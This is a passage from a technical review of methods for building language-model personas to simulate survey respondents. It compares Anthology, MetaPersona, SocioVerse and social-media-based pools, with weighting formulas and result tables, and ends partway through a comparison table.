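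They suggest that the explanation is *salience*, or how much something is on a person's mind. A survey asks everyone about every topic on its list, and records where they stand but not always how much they care. Someone who gives the National Rifle Association 5 points out of 100 may not think about it again for four years. In the persona, that answer becomes "You hate the NRA", and the model receives the sentence before every decision about every post. Even a sentence like "You never talk about politics" might make the distortion worse, because it mentions politics.

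If salience is the problem, adding other interests to the personas might reduce the influence of politics. Michailidis and colleagues tested this by adding "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. The additions did not change political polarization in any version. As the political statements were removed, the simulated users began to divide over soccer, though never as strongly as over politics. This fits the salience explanation, because the remaining statements seem to gain influence when others are removed, but it does not prove it. The training data may contain more about Democrats who dislike Republicans than about soccer fans who avoid everyone else.

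*The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026), a shorter workshop paper on the same experiment, had suggested enriching personas beyond what surveys provide, and the result also casts doubt on that advice. But one sentence about soccer is a weak form of enrichment, and a two-hour interview might do better because people mostly bring up what matters to them. Social media posts should have the same advantage, but the simulated users that Nudo and colleagues built from election tweets became caricatures too.

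### Party explains too much in short personas too

Over-weighting also occurs without love and hate lists, so it may not be specific to that unusually blunt way of describing people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found it with basic personas that contain only age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They gave these personas to Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-6.1-Sol and compared the answers with those of real people in up to three US surveys.

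Party identity explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Simulated answers on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real ones. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged hold consistent ideologies, but almost all the simulated people held consistent ideologies. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of the three models, produced the most extreme results, although answering all the questions in one call may have made its answers more consistent.

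The same personas overreacted to news. In a real experiment, reading an article that framed a topic in a particular way shifted people's opinions on it by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, while the opinions of the people simulated with Qwen shifted by 0.64.

### Anthology: the story first, the attributes afterwards

An early attempt to improve on attribute lists is Anthology, by Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. Instead of describing a person who fits a table row, the method collects life stories and then looks for the one that fits the row best:

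1. A language model answers the request "Tell me about yourself" about 10,000 times. In one published story, the narrator is in their 60s and grew up poor in the backwoods, with a mother who spent the narrator's allowance on roses.
2. With a story in its prompt, the model answers questions about age, income, party and so on several times. The shares of its answers give probabilities, since a story may not mention the narrator's income at all.
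3. A program scores how well each story fits each respondent in the real survey and matches them.
4. The model receives the matched story together with the respondent's demographic facts, and answers the survey questions in order, with its earlier answers in view.

The score for respondent $i$ and story $j$ is the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator has each of the respondent's attributes:

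$$w_{ij} = \prod_{l} P(d_{jl} = t_{il}).$$

Here $t_{il}$ is the respondent's value for attribute $l$ and $d_{jl}$ is the narrator's. If a story's narrator is a woman with probability 0.9, between 50 and 64 with probability 0.5 and a Republican with probability 0.4, the story scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18 for a Republican woman of 52. The program can give every respondent a different story, or give each respondent the highest-scoring one and reuse some stories. Moon and colleagues call the second option greedy matching.

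Anthology uses *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not had the further training that makes a chat assistant. It reports that chat models gave short, evasive answers to "Tell me about yourself" and were too positive and too liberal in surveys. Using base models reduces this bias, but the life stories are still invented. They come in many voices, and matching corrects the mix of ages, parties and incomes. It does not correct other details. If too many narrators grew up hungry, for example, matching on age and party will not reveal it.

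The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from real answers in three Pew surveys, with six to eight questions each. The list in each case is the better of two attribute lists, one written as a biography and the other as questions and answers. The same research group evaluated the last model in a later test.

| Answering model | Persona | Biomedical and food issues | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
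|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Attribute list | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| | Story written from the attributes | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| | Story matched afterwards | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Attribute list | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| | Story written from the attributes | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| | Story matched afterwards | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2026 test) | Attribute list | 0.235 | 0.346 | 0.180 |
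| | Story matched afterwards | 0.147 | 0.218 | 0.139 |
| Two halves of the real sample | | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Moon and colleagues write that Anthology consistently beat the other methods, but their results are less consistent than that. With Llama-3-70B, matched stories were 3 to 10 percent closer to the real answers than the better-performing list. With Mixtral, matched stories were further from the real answers than a plain list on two of the three surveys. The abstract's improvements of up to 18 and 27 percent come from comparing stories matched to respondents with stories assigned at random.

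Stories written from the attributes are the closest equivalent to Denise's persona, which a model expanded from a table row. The stories did worse than the better list on all three surveys with Llama-3-70B, but better on two of them with Mixtral.

Kang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Anthology, considered its stories too short. They interviewed base models using open questions from an oral history project. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray text such as web code. The resulting 40,000 stories averaged 2,500 tokens (word pieces), about five times as long as Anthology's. Kang and colleagues then tested harder questions, about what partisans think of the other party and what they believe the other party thinks of them. The simulated answers were up to 87 percent closer to real people's than those from earlier methods.

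*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents a website with 35,000 interview-type stories, where researchers can run such surveys without programming. On the three Pew surveys that Moon and colleagues had used, its matched stories were 23 to 37 percent closer to the real answers than the better list, although the answering model was much smaller than the original ones. The stories were also longer, the pool larger and the model different, so it is unclear which change helped. The distances from the real answers were still about 2.5 times the distance between two halves of the real sample on the first two surveys, and 1.7 times on the third.

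### Noise can look like independence of mind

A long story might reduce the over-weighting of the party label, though Anthology was not designed for that. Bang and colleagues tested this with a survey in which 622 people answered 14 questions on five topics, and most answered them again ten days later. They compared the correlations between all pairs of questions in the simulated and real answers, and combined the differences into one error score. They also measured how consistent a persona's answers were when the model drew them twice.

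Consistency matters because random answers correlate with nothing. Someone who tosses a coin on every question will look like an independent thinker in a table of correlations. A persona method can therefore reduce excessive correlations simply by making simulated people answer erratically.

These are the results for Qwen after the researchers adjusted every method's answers to match the real shares within each party. In the last two columns, 1 means the same as real people.

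| Persona | Correlation error | Consistency | Correlation between unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Attributes only | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Story written from the attributes | 1.46 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| The same, with consistent answers | 2.29 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| Anthology | 1.87 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Method of Bang and colleagues | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

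Stories written from the attributes seem to solve the problem in the third row, but the excessive correlations returned when the researchers made the model favour its most likely answers so that each persona was as consistent as a real person. Anthology overcorrected, making unrelated opinions less connected than they really are. The test was not ideal for Anthology because it used Qwen, an instruction-tuned model of the kind Moon and colleagues advise against.

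The erratic answers would be especially harmful in a study of changing opinions. Within ten days, 8.1 percent of the real people switched sides on a question. The ordinary persona methods produced switching rates of 14.9 to 18.1 percent with Qwen, so a simulated panel would show a marked shift in public opinion that had not occurred.

Bang and colleagues' own remedy gives each persona stable reasons to disagree with their party. A program draws three things at random for each person:

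- how closely they follow politics
- how important six values, such as tradition and security, are to them
- on which topics they are more liberal or more conservative than others who share their politics.

People who follow politics closely never deviate from their party, while those who rarely follow politics deviate on about 80 percent of topics. The persona might then describe a strong Democrat whose views on climate policy are somewhat more conservative than those of similar people.

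These deviations are invented too, but a program draws them evenly in both directions, so they shouldn't move the whole population to one side. They address over-weighting. At 90 percent of human consistency, the method had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of survey and open model, although its error was still well above the error between two real samples. Removing the deviations on topics raised the error from 1.68 to 1.85. Replacing all the new attributes with hobbies and daily routines raised it to 2.10, which agrees with the soccer test's finding that extra personal detail doesn't help if it is unrelated to the questions.

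The method requires the persona to name every topic the survey covers, because a stated deviation does not carry over to other topics. The adjustment needs real results by party. With GPT-6.1-Sol, simply telling the model that real people often hold mixed views gave a lower error (1.91 against 2.22) when the researchers adjusted the answers within each party. All three surveys are American, and a country with seven parties might need a different design.

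### MetaPersona: attributes from published studies

Adding relevant attributes requires knowing which ones are relevant. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, take them from published research. They had GPT-5.2 read the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of human behaviour in psychology, economics, political science and related fields, and record which attributes each one measured and how they were connected. For a new simulation, the system works in five steps:

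1. It retrieves the 100 studies that best fit the topic, and a model picks the 20 most relevant.
2. A model merges attributes that have different names but mean the same thing. The links between them form a graph from demographic facts to psychological attributes to the outcome.
3. The system keeps the psychological attributes, usually three, that have the most links to both demographic facts and the outcome.
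4. It draws people from microdata, so that their demographic facts fit together.
5. It draws each person's psychological attributes, given their demographic facts.

For a study of who believes false news, Denise might receive a score for cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition before trusting it.

The last step uses a *Gaussian copula*, a way of drawing several related values when each has a distribution of its own. The program first draws a set of correlated numbers $u_j$ from a normal distribution, then converts each one:

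$$z_j = F_j^{-1}(\Phi(u_j)).$$

$\Phi$ converts $u_j$ to a rank in the population, and $F_j^{-1}$ gives the value of attribute $j$ at that rank. For example, $u_j = 1$ has rank 0.84, so the person gets the score at the 84th percentile. Because the $u_j$ are correlated, people who score high on one attribute tend to score high or low on another, depending on the sign of the correlation.

MetaPersona only partly addresses invention. The published studies determine which attributes a persona has and whether a link is positive or negative. But abstracts rarely report how an attribute is distributed, and most don't report the strength of a link, so GPT-5.2 supplies both the strength and the shape of the distribution, such as a bell curve. Two people checked the annotations for 100 papers against the full texts and found 88 percent of the shapes at least partly plausible, which is a weaker standard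 than measuring them.

Ye and colleagues compared MetaPersona with three other kinds of persona on three tasks. In the first, 1,000 simulated people judged whether 20 news headlines were real. In the second, 2,915 rated their agreement that governments should reduce income differences. In the third, 2,000 software developers gave their opinion and use of AI tools. Each simulated person shared the demographic facts of a real respondent. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the real answers, which is comparable only within a task:

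| Task | Answering model | Attributes only | Story written from attributes | Attributes chosen by the model | MetaPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.303 | 0.257 | **0.118** |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.172 | 0.151 | **0.065** |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.257 | **0.045** |
| Income differences | GPT-5.2 | 0.583 | 0.627 | **0.570** | 0.642 |
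| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.416 | 0.444 | **0.360** | 0.524 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.630 | 0.371 | 0.774 | **0.364** |
| AI tools | GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.863 | 0.871 | **0.616** |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.931 | 0.900 | **0.736** | 0.763 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.477 | 0.773 | 0.605 | **0.466** |

MetaPersona came first in six of the nine comparisons. Its advantage was largest for the headlines, where simulated people are usually too good at the task. With attributes only, GPT-5.2 got about five more headlines out of 20 right than the real respondents did on average, and MetaPersona reduced this gap to about two and a half. A low score for cognitive reflection probably leads the model to make mistakes. On income differences, MetaPersona had the largest distance of the four methods with two of the models.

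The stories in this comparison only loosely follow Anthology's method. The model wrote them from the demographic facts, so the results offer little evidence about stories that are written first and matched to demographics afterwards. The results do agree with Moon and colleagues' finding that expanding a table row into a life story often brings no benefit.

For AI tools, MetaPersona also matched individual developers better. Ye and colleagues scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With GPT-5.2, MetaPersona scored 0.320 and the best alternative scored 0.073. The added attributes are drawn at random based only on a person's demographic facts, so they can't contain anything new about that person. The gain must come from showing the model how facts such as age or experience bear on the answer.

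Creating personas from the database is also cheaper. The database cost nearly $2,000 to annotate, but the personas for a task then cost less than 50 cents, compared with $8.52 to $27.68 for the life stories, because only the graph needs calls to a language model. The saving is small for most simulations, since running the personas costs more than writing them.

MetaPersona does little to reduce over-weighting, because the answering model still receives each attribute as a statement about the person. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to test two correlations that are weak in real data. The real correlation between education and support for reducing income differences was 0.043, and all four methods exaggerated it, with MetaPersona at 0.123 and attributes alone at 0.107. The real correlation between a developer's seniority and their opinion of AI tools was 0.041. MetaPersona came closest at 0.077,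 still almost twice the real value. Researchers using such personas would still have to remove statements layer by layer, as Michailidis and colleagues did, to see which ones produce the result.

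## How can a pool of social media users be made to resemble a population?

A pool of social media users has a different mix of people from the population because its members chose to join a platform and write on it. Personas built from census tables have roughly the right mix, but a model has invented most of their details, whereas the users' details come from real people. Researchers can correct the pool's mix by weighting users, by finding a suitable user for each respondent in a real survey, or by keeping the users whose simulated answers look most like those of a real population.

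### Who uses a platform, and who writes on it

YouTube and Facebook are the most widely used platforms in the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026). Synthia and the pipeline of Hu and colleagues instead use Bluesky, Reddit, Twitter and old blogs, where posts are mostly text and researchers can get them in bulk. In Pew's 2025 survey, 26 percent of US adults said they used Reddit, 21 percent X and 4 percent Bluesky. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the early adopters of a single platform may have an unusual social make-up.

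Most users also write very little. Pew found in 2021 that the most active quarter of US adults on Twitter produced 97 percent of that group's tweets. The persona pipelines narrow the group further. Synthia requires at least 100 posts, and Hu and colleagues require at least six long ones. A 70-year-old who meets these minimums uses a platform that most people that age don't, and writes more on it than most of its users.

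### Weighting, and what wrong labels do to it

The simplest correction gives each user a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Suppose a pool has 70 young and 30 old users, and the population is 40 percent young and 60 percent old. Each young user gets a weight of 40/70 = 0.57, and each old user gets 60/30 = 2.0. With these weights, the pool has the same age mix as the population.

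The price is precision. If a few people count for many, their quirks count for many too. Survey statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted people who would give an average of about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{70 \times 0.57^2 + 30 \times 2.0^2} \approx 70.$$

The 100 users therefore provide about as much information as 70 would. The loss is modest but grows quickly as the pool gets more lopsided. With 95 young users and 5 old ones, the effective sample size would be about 14.

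All this assumes that the researcher knows who is old. Social media users rarely state their age, and even more rarely their income or party, so a model usually guesses them from the posts. Suppose the guesses are right for 80 percent of the young and 80 percent of the old:

| | Really young | Really old | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled young | 56 | 6 | 62 | 0.65 |
| Labelled old | 14 | 24 | 38 | 1.58 |

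The weights bring the users labelled old to 60 percent of the pool, but only about 42 percent of the weighted pool is actually old (24 × 1.58 + 6 × 0.65). A researcher who checked the labels would see a perfect match and not notice the error.

A researcher can estimate the labels' error rates, for example by asking a few hundred users their real age, and then correct for them. In this pool, users labelled old would need 94 percent of the total weight for the true share of old users to reach 60 percent, which would reduce the effective sample size to about 43. Inaccurate labels therefore reduce either accuracy or precision.

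Like raking, weighting can't add a group that is missing from the pool. If nobody in the pool is over 80, the researcher has to use people in their seventies instead or get personas from another source. Every group in the pool also lacks people who have never posted, which is harder to notice, so the 30 old users in the example have to represent those people too. If old people who post are angrier about politics than those who don't, a weight of 2.0 doubles the influence of the angrier ones.

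### SocioVerse: a pool of ten million

A larger pool has more people in every rare group. *SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation system with a pool of about 1 million users of X and 9.2 million users of Rednote, a Chinese social network. The pool has an average of 30 posts per X user but only 4.5 per Rednote user, which is little to judge a person by.

To label so many people, SocioVerse first had three large language models guess the attributes of a subset of users from their posts. Seven people labelled the same users without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models' majority vote 96 percent of the time for X and 85 percent for Rednote. SocioVerse then trained small classifiers on the majority votes and ran them on the whole pool. On X, the classifiers matched the majority vote on age for 90 percent of test users, gender for 88 percent, party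 for 85 percent, ideology for 81 percent and race for 78 percent. SocioVerse did not ask the users themselves, and the human annotators could judge only from the posts.

SocioVerse needs all five of these labels for each user to simulate a US presidential election. If the errors were independent, about 43 percent of the users would have five correct labels (0.90 × 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.81 × 0.78). The real figure is probably somewhat higher, since a classifier that gets someone's party right will usually get their ideology right too.

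The system rakes the population of each state to known totals for the five attributes. In most states the raking did not converge, which happens when the targets conflict or when needed combinations are missing. The remaining gaps were below 5 percent for 888 of the 918 targets. The 331,836 simulated voters, about one for every thousand Americans, answered 49 questions.

With Qwen2.5-72B as the answering model, the simulation picked the right winner in 92 percent of the states, and its vote shares were typically 3.7 points off. Most states vote the same way in one election after another, so the winners are an easy test. The more informative experiment removed parts of the method and measured the typical error in the vote share of the battleground states:

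| Answering model | Full method | Without the users' posts | Without posts and with random demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.386 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.370 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.323 |

Almost all the accuracy comes from the demographic mix. The posts reduced the error by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, although with Llama they also raised the share of battleground states with the right winner from 53 to 73 percent. The demographic mix includes party and ideology, and the numbers of Democrats and Republicans in a state already predict most of its result. With random demographics, the error was 37 points in states that split nearly evenly, so almost all the simulated voters must have chosen the same side.

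The other two tests of SocioVerse provide less evidence about real people. One simulated how Rednote users would react to the release of ChatGPT. The researchers drew 20,000 users with the same mix of gender, age, education and spending level as the users interested in technology, and compared their answers with those of users who had actually discussed ChatGPT. A language model gave the answers for both groups, so a good match shows that the two groups of personas resemble each other, but isn't direct evidence of what the users thought.

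The last test used 16,000 simulated people to reproduce how Chinese households divide their spending. The simulated people were based on real social media users, but the official figures gave only average incomes by region, so the researchers drew each person's income from a formula with one curve for most people and another for the richest tenth. The models' answers came close to real spending on daily necessities and were furthest off on housing.

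### Finding a persona for each respondent

Weighting works with groups, while Anthology and Synthia look for a persona to stand in for each respondent in a real survey. Both use Anthology's matching score, which multiplies probabilities and so handles uncertain labels better than a single guess does. Synthia calculates the score from five attributes.

Suppose a survey has two Republican women over 65 and one young Democratic man, and the pool has three personas:

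| | Score for either woman | Score for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Persona 1, probably an older Republican woman | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Persona 2, a woman of uncertain age and party | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Persona 3, probably a young Democratic man | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Greedy matching can reuse personas, so it gives both women persona 1 and leaves persona 2 unused. One-to-one matching uses each persona at most once and looks for the assignment with the highest total score, so one of the women gets persona 2.

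Greedy matching finds closer matches but reuses personas, which reduces precision just as large weights do. If 600 respondents over 65 share 20 personas, their simulated answers are based on only 20 life stories. This is a particular risk for Synthia, which had about 3,000 personas from a platform of early adopters. Researchers who use greedy matching should report how many different personas each group contains.

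Moon and colleagues compared the two methods with random assignment on a Pew survey about biomedical and food issues. The numbers are Wasserstein distances from the real answers:

| Answering model | Random | One-to-one | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.270 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.274 | 0.257 | 0.247 |

Most of the benefit comes from matching life stories to respondents instead of assigning them at random. In every version the model also received the respondent's own demographic facts, so random assignment could pair a student's facts with a pensioner's life story. Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding such contradictions. One-to-one matching was only slightly worse, and a larger pool narrows the gap further because more good candidates remain for the last respondents. Kang and colleagues, who had 40,000 stories, used one-to-one matching.

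The website that Yu and colleagues built counts each of its 34,907 stories fractionally towards several groups instead of assigning it to one. A narrator who is over 65 with probability 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a person in that group and 0.4 of a person in younger groups. This preserves uncertainty that a single label would hide, but it helps only if the probabilities are accurate, and they too come from a language model.

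Matching the population's proportions does not make the simulation equally accurate for all groups. With Anthology and Llama-3-70B, the distance from the real answers was 0.200 for respondents under 50, 0.242 for those aged 50 to 64, and 0.303 for those aged 65 and over. It was 0.233 for white respondents and 0.311 for everyone else. Noise from smaller samples explains little of the gap, since two random halves of the real respondents differed by 0.077 in the youngest group and 0.102 in the oldest. Moon and colleagues attribute the gap to small groups having fewer personas to choose from, which gives each respondent a worse match even when the group has its proper share of the pool. They suggest over-representing such groups in the pool. This is easy with generated stories, but a social media pool would need more real users from those groups, such as older people.

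### Selecting people by their answers

Hu and colleagues select people by personality instead of demographic labels. The answering model fills in a personality questionnaire for each of the 160,000 short personas from Reddit, Twitter and blogs. The questionnaire's 50 statements, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, measure the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The selected personas' answers should resemble about a million answer sheets that real people from 223 countries and regions filled in online.

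The method first looks for personas whose answers are common among real people but rare in the pool. Write $x_i$ for the answer sheet of persona $i$ and $y_j$ for that of real person $j$. To estimate how common an answer sheet $x$ is, the program places a small bell-shaped curve on each of the $M$ real sheets and averages their heights at $x$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

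Here $h = 0.2$ is the width of the curves, and $\lVert x - y_j\rVert$ is the distance between two answer sheets. The formula omits a constant factor that cancels in the next step. The same calculation on the personas' sheets gives $g(x)$, and the importance weight is the ratio of the two densities:

$$w_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

The program ranks the personas by this ratio and keeps the top 70 percent. At this point, all the remaining personas count equally, whether their ratio was slightly above the cut-off or a hundred times higher.

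The second stage uses *optimal transport*, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. The cost of pairing persona $i$ with real person $j$ is the squared difference between their answers, with a weight $\omega_k$ for the importance of each statement $k$:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k \omega_k (x_{ik} - y_{jk})^2.$$

The program then looks for the cheapest plan $\Gamma$ that spreads every persona over the real people, where each persona has the same amount to give and each real person the same amount to receive. An added term, with strength $\varepsilon = 0.08$, blurs the plan slightly so that a fast algorithm can find it. The algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both sets of totals are right, which is the same procedure as raking. The average cost per persona determines the chance of being drawn:

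$$\bar c_i = \frac{\sum_j \Gamma_{ij} C_{ij}}{\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}}, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{e^{-\bar c_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-\bar c_k/\tau}}.$$

A small $\tau$ makes the draw strict, and a large $\tau$ makes it nearly random. Finally, the program draws as many personas as the researcher wants (5,000 by default) and can draw the same one more than once.

### What the formulas do to typical and unusual people

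An invented example with a single trait makes the two stages easier to follow. Suppose that answer sheets come in only three kinds, quiet, average and outgoing, one step apart, and that $\tau = 1$:

| | Quiet | Average | Outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Pool of 100 personas | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Importance weight | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| After keeping the top 70 | 28.6% | 57.1% | 14.3% |
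| After the transport stage | 30.6% | 54.1% | 15.3% |

The cut removes the personas with the lowest ratio until 70 are left. Outgoing people have the lowest ratio, so it removes 30 of the 40 outgoing personas, which is too many. A cut at 60 percent would remove all of them. In the transport stage there are too many average personas, so some have to be matched to quiet or outgoing real people. This raises the mean cost of the average personas to 0.125, and the program draws them less often. But the stage can only reduce kinds of personas that are too common. The outgoing personas already have the lowest possible cost, zero, and they stay below 20 percent.

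Drawing personas in proportion to their importance weights would have given exactly 30, 50 and 20 percent. But with 50 questions instead of one trait, the weights would probably be so unequal that a few personas would make up most of the sample, greatly reducing the effective sample size. The cut-off avoids this but gives a rougher match.

The number of questions also affects who counts as typical. If the program uses the raw answers and a width of 0.2, a real person who differs from a persona by one point on one statement contributes only about four millionths as much to the density as someone with identical answers ($e^{-12.5}$). The ratio therefore mostly measures how close a persona is to its nearest real neighbours. A persona that gives the pool's stock answers gets a low ratio because many others in the pool give them too, and an eccentric persona gets one because even among a million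 people nobody answers quite like it. The transport stage also disadvantages eccentric personas, because most real people near the edge of a distribution are closer to the middle than these personas are, and pairing with them has a higher transport cost.

The selected personas still include unusual people. When Hu and colleagues plotted extraversion against emotional stability for 1,000 personas from each of several sets, the selected personas reached the shy and anxious regions that were nearly empty in other sets. Selection may leave out people with rare combinations of answers rather than people with a low score on one trait.

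The method depends entirely on $x_i$, which the answering model produces. If that model makes everyone too agreeable, as chat models tend to do, the selection favours people whose personas are disagreeable enough to get ordinary scores. The resulting pool contains too many disagreeable people, which offsets the model's bias. That may be useful in a simulation with the same model, but another model could play these people as described, and the group would be too hostile. Even before selection, the distance between the pool's scores and the real scores varies with the answering model, from 0.12 per trait with Phi-4 to 0.27 with Llama-3-70B. A researcher who changes the answering model should repeat the selection.

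The target is also biased, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because the real answer sheets come from people who found a personality test online and chose to take it in English. Their method therefore makes one self-selected group of internet users resemble another, much larger one, and how well the result matches any country's general population is unknown.

### How much the selection adds

Hu and colleagues report an average over four distance measures, where lower is better. For the questionnaire used in the selection, they also average over three answering models. The other three questionnaires measure concern for future consequences, perseverance, and traits associated with firstborn children.

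| Persona set | Questionnaire used for selection | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best set from other sources | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Unselected social media pool | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| Random 5,000 from the pool | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Selected 5,000 | 0.186 | 0.226 |

In both columns, the best persona set from other sources is the short descriptions that people wrote for a dialogue dataset. Selection reduces the error by 29 percent on the questionnaire used for selection and by 5 percent on the other three. The larger reduction is expected, since the personas were chosen to match that questionnaire. On the other three, selection accounts for about an eighth of the selected personas' advantage over the best other set, and the social media pool accounts for the rest.

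The pool's advantage depends on rewriting the posts. Without that step, its distance was 0.32 per trait, worse than the 0.26 of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas.

The gain from selection was small but mostly held up in five repeated runs with smaller samples. On the perseverance questionnaire, one measure showed no real improvement (23.19 for random personas and 23.17 for selected ones). In a benchmark of social science experiments, selection raised the accuracy of the simulated responses from 71.6 to 72.3 percent.

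Applying the same selection to other people's persona sets raised their accuracy on the social science experiments by 1.7 to 2.3 points, a larger gain than for the social media pool. But the best of these sets, Nemotron-Personas, reached only 71.2 percent after selection, which is lower than the social media personas scored without it.

The choice of questionnaire matters as well. Hu and colleagues repeated the selection with each of the three smaller questionnaires as the target and tested the result on the others. The distances per trait hardly differed from those of randomly chosen personas, and were sometimes slightly larger. On future consequences, for example, the distance was 0.198 for personas selected with the firstborn questionnaire, 0.197 for random personas and 0.195 for personas selected with the broad personality questionnaire. A researcher therefore can't expect a match on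 just any convenient survey to carry over to a different subject.

Selection also does little to correct the correlations between traits. In the simulated answers, they differed from the real ones by 0.38 on average before selection and 0.37 after. Choosing among personas can change the proportion of each kind, but the answering model still determines which answers occur together.

Hu and colleagues also compared their method with the two main sampling methods in SocioVerse, raking and direct sampling from a known joint distribution. The distance per trait started at 0.22 and fell to 0.21 with raking, 0.20 with direct sampling, 0.18 with the density ratio alone and 0.16 with the full two-stage method. But Zhang and colleagues designed the SocioVerse samplers to balance attributes such as age and party, so testing on a personality questionnaire strongly favours the newer method. An election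 forecast would probably favour raking.

### Rewriting people for a named group

Sometimes a researcher needs a group that the pool barely contains, such as American teenagers or residents of Hong Kong. For these cases, Hu and colleagues use a language model to write two search requests for each selected persona, one detailed and one broad. They then train a small embedding model to place each request close to its own persona and far from others that don't fit. Given a request such as "first-year college students in the United States", this model retrieves the nearest personas, and Qwen2.5-72B rewrites them for the target group.

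The rewriting changes a lot. In one published example, the original persona is a young woman in Penticton, Canada, who does yoga or walks in the morning, struggles with an early work schedule and sometimes gets injured. For a survey of US high-school students, she becomes Alex, 16, who lives in suburban California with her parents and a younger brother, does well at school, runs on the track team and keeps a journal. Alex keeps the morning exercise and the injuries but has a new age, country, family and school.

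In another example, a 25-year-old married man who earns $145,000 to $160,000 together with his wife and is saving for a house becomes Markus from Munich. His wife is now called Lisa, their income is in euros, and he supports welfare policies and puts collective well-being above individualism. The original persona contained no views on welfare, but the prompt had asked for a German with "typical views on family life, work-life balance, and social welfare", so the model added them. For Hong Kong, the prompt asks for a worldview representative of the general population. Such instructions bring back the problem of sampled personas, because the model that rewrites the personas supplies the opinions that the survey will measure. They also push every rewritten person towards the group average.

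Hu and colleagues had four annotators check 210 rewritten personas for lost traits and for unsupported or stereotypical additions. The annotators flagged 9, and GPT-5.5 flagged 12. These low numbers fit the scoring guide, which accepts added details if they are plausible and natural for the group, so a rewritten persona can pass even if most of its facts are invented.

The benefit varied widely between surveys. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance per question:

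| Survey | Unselected pool, not rewritten | Retrieved and rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Health survey of US high-school students | 0.442 | 0.290 |
| World Values Survey, East Asia | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| World Values Survey, North America | 0.815 | 0.774 |
| World Values Survey, Western Europe | 0.846 | 0.790 |

The error fell by a third for the teenagers but by only 2 to 7 percent for the regional surveys of values. The instruction to describe an American student probably accounts for some of the gain for teenagers, since the original personas mostly describe adults. Hu and colleagues did not test personas of American students that the model wrote without starting from real users, which would have shown how much those users contribute.

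Their experiment with the size of the pool suggests that the original users matter. When the search could choose from only 1,000 personas, the rewritten students had an error of 0.433, almost as high as without any rewriting. With 5,000 it was 0.290, and with 80,000 it was 0.285. A model that ignored the retrieved personas would have done as well with 1,000 as with 80,000. So the rewritten personas keep something of the real users, perhaps their habits and the variety among them, even if the woman from Penticton is no longer recognisable in Alex.

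## Which personas give answers closest to those of real people?

A fair comparison of different kinds of persona requires the same questions and the same answering model for all of them. Hu and colleagues did this with personality questionnaires, and personas from social media came closer to real people's scores than other sets did. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did the same with opinion surveys, comparing Synthia's life stories with Anthology's and with the short descriptions that people had written for a dialogue dataset.

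### Synthia and Anthology on two Pew surveys

The test used two Pew Research Center surveys of US adults. The first, from 2018, has eight questions about food, such as how likely genetically modified foods are to cause health problems. The second, from 2021, has six questions about how excited or concerned people would be if AI programs could do things such as diagnose medical problems. Each real respondent was paired with a persona by greedy matching on age, gender, education, income and race, and a base model answered the questions as that persona.

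In a first round, one model with 12 billion parameters did all the work. In a second round, Rahimzadeh and colleagues used three small models in every combination, with one guessing the personas' demographics and one answering the survey, and averaged the nine results. The table shows the earth mover's distance from the real answers:

| Persona set | Writing model | Food, first round | AI, first round | Food, nine combinations | AI, nine combinations |
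|---|---|---|---|---|---|
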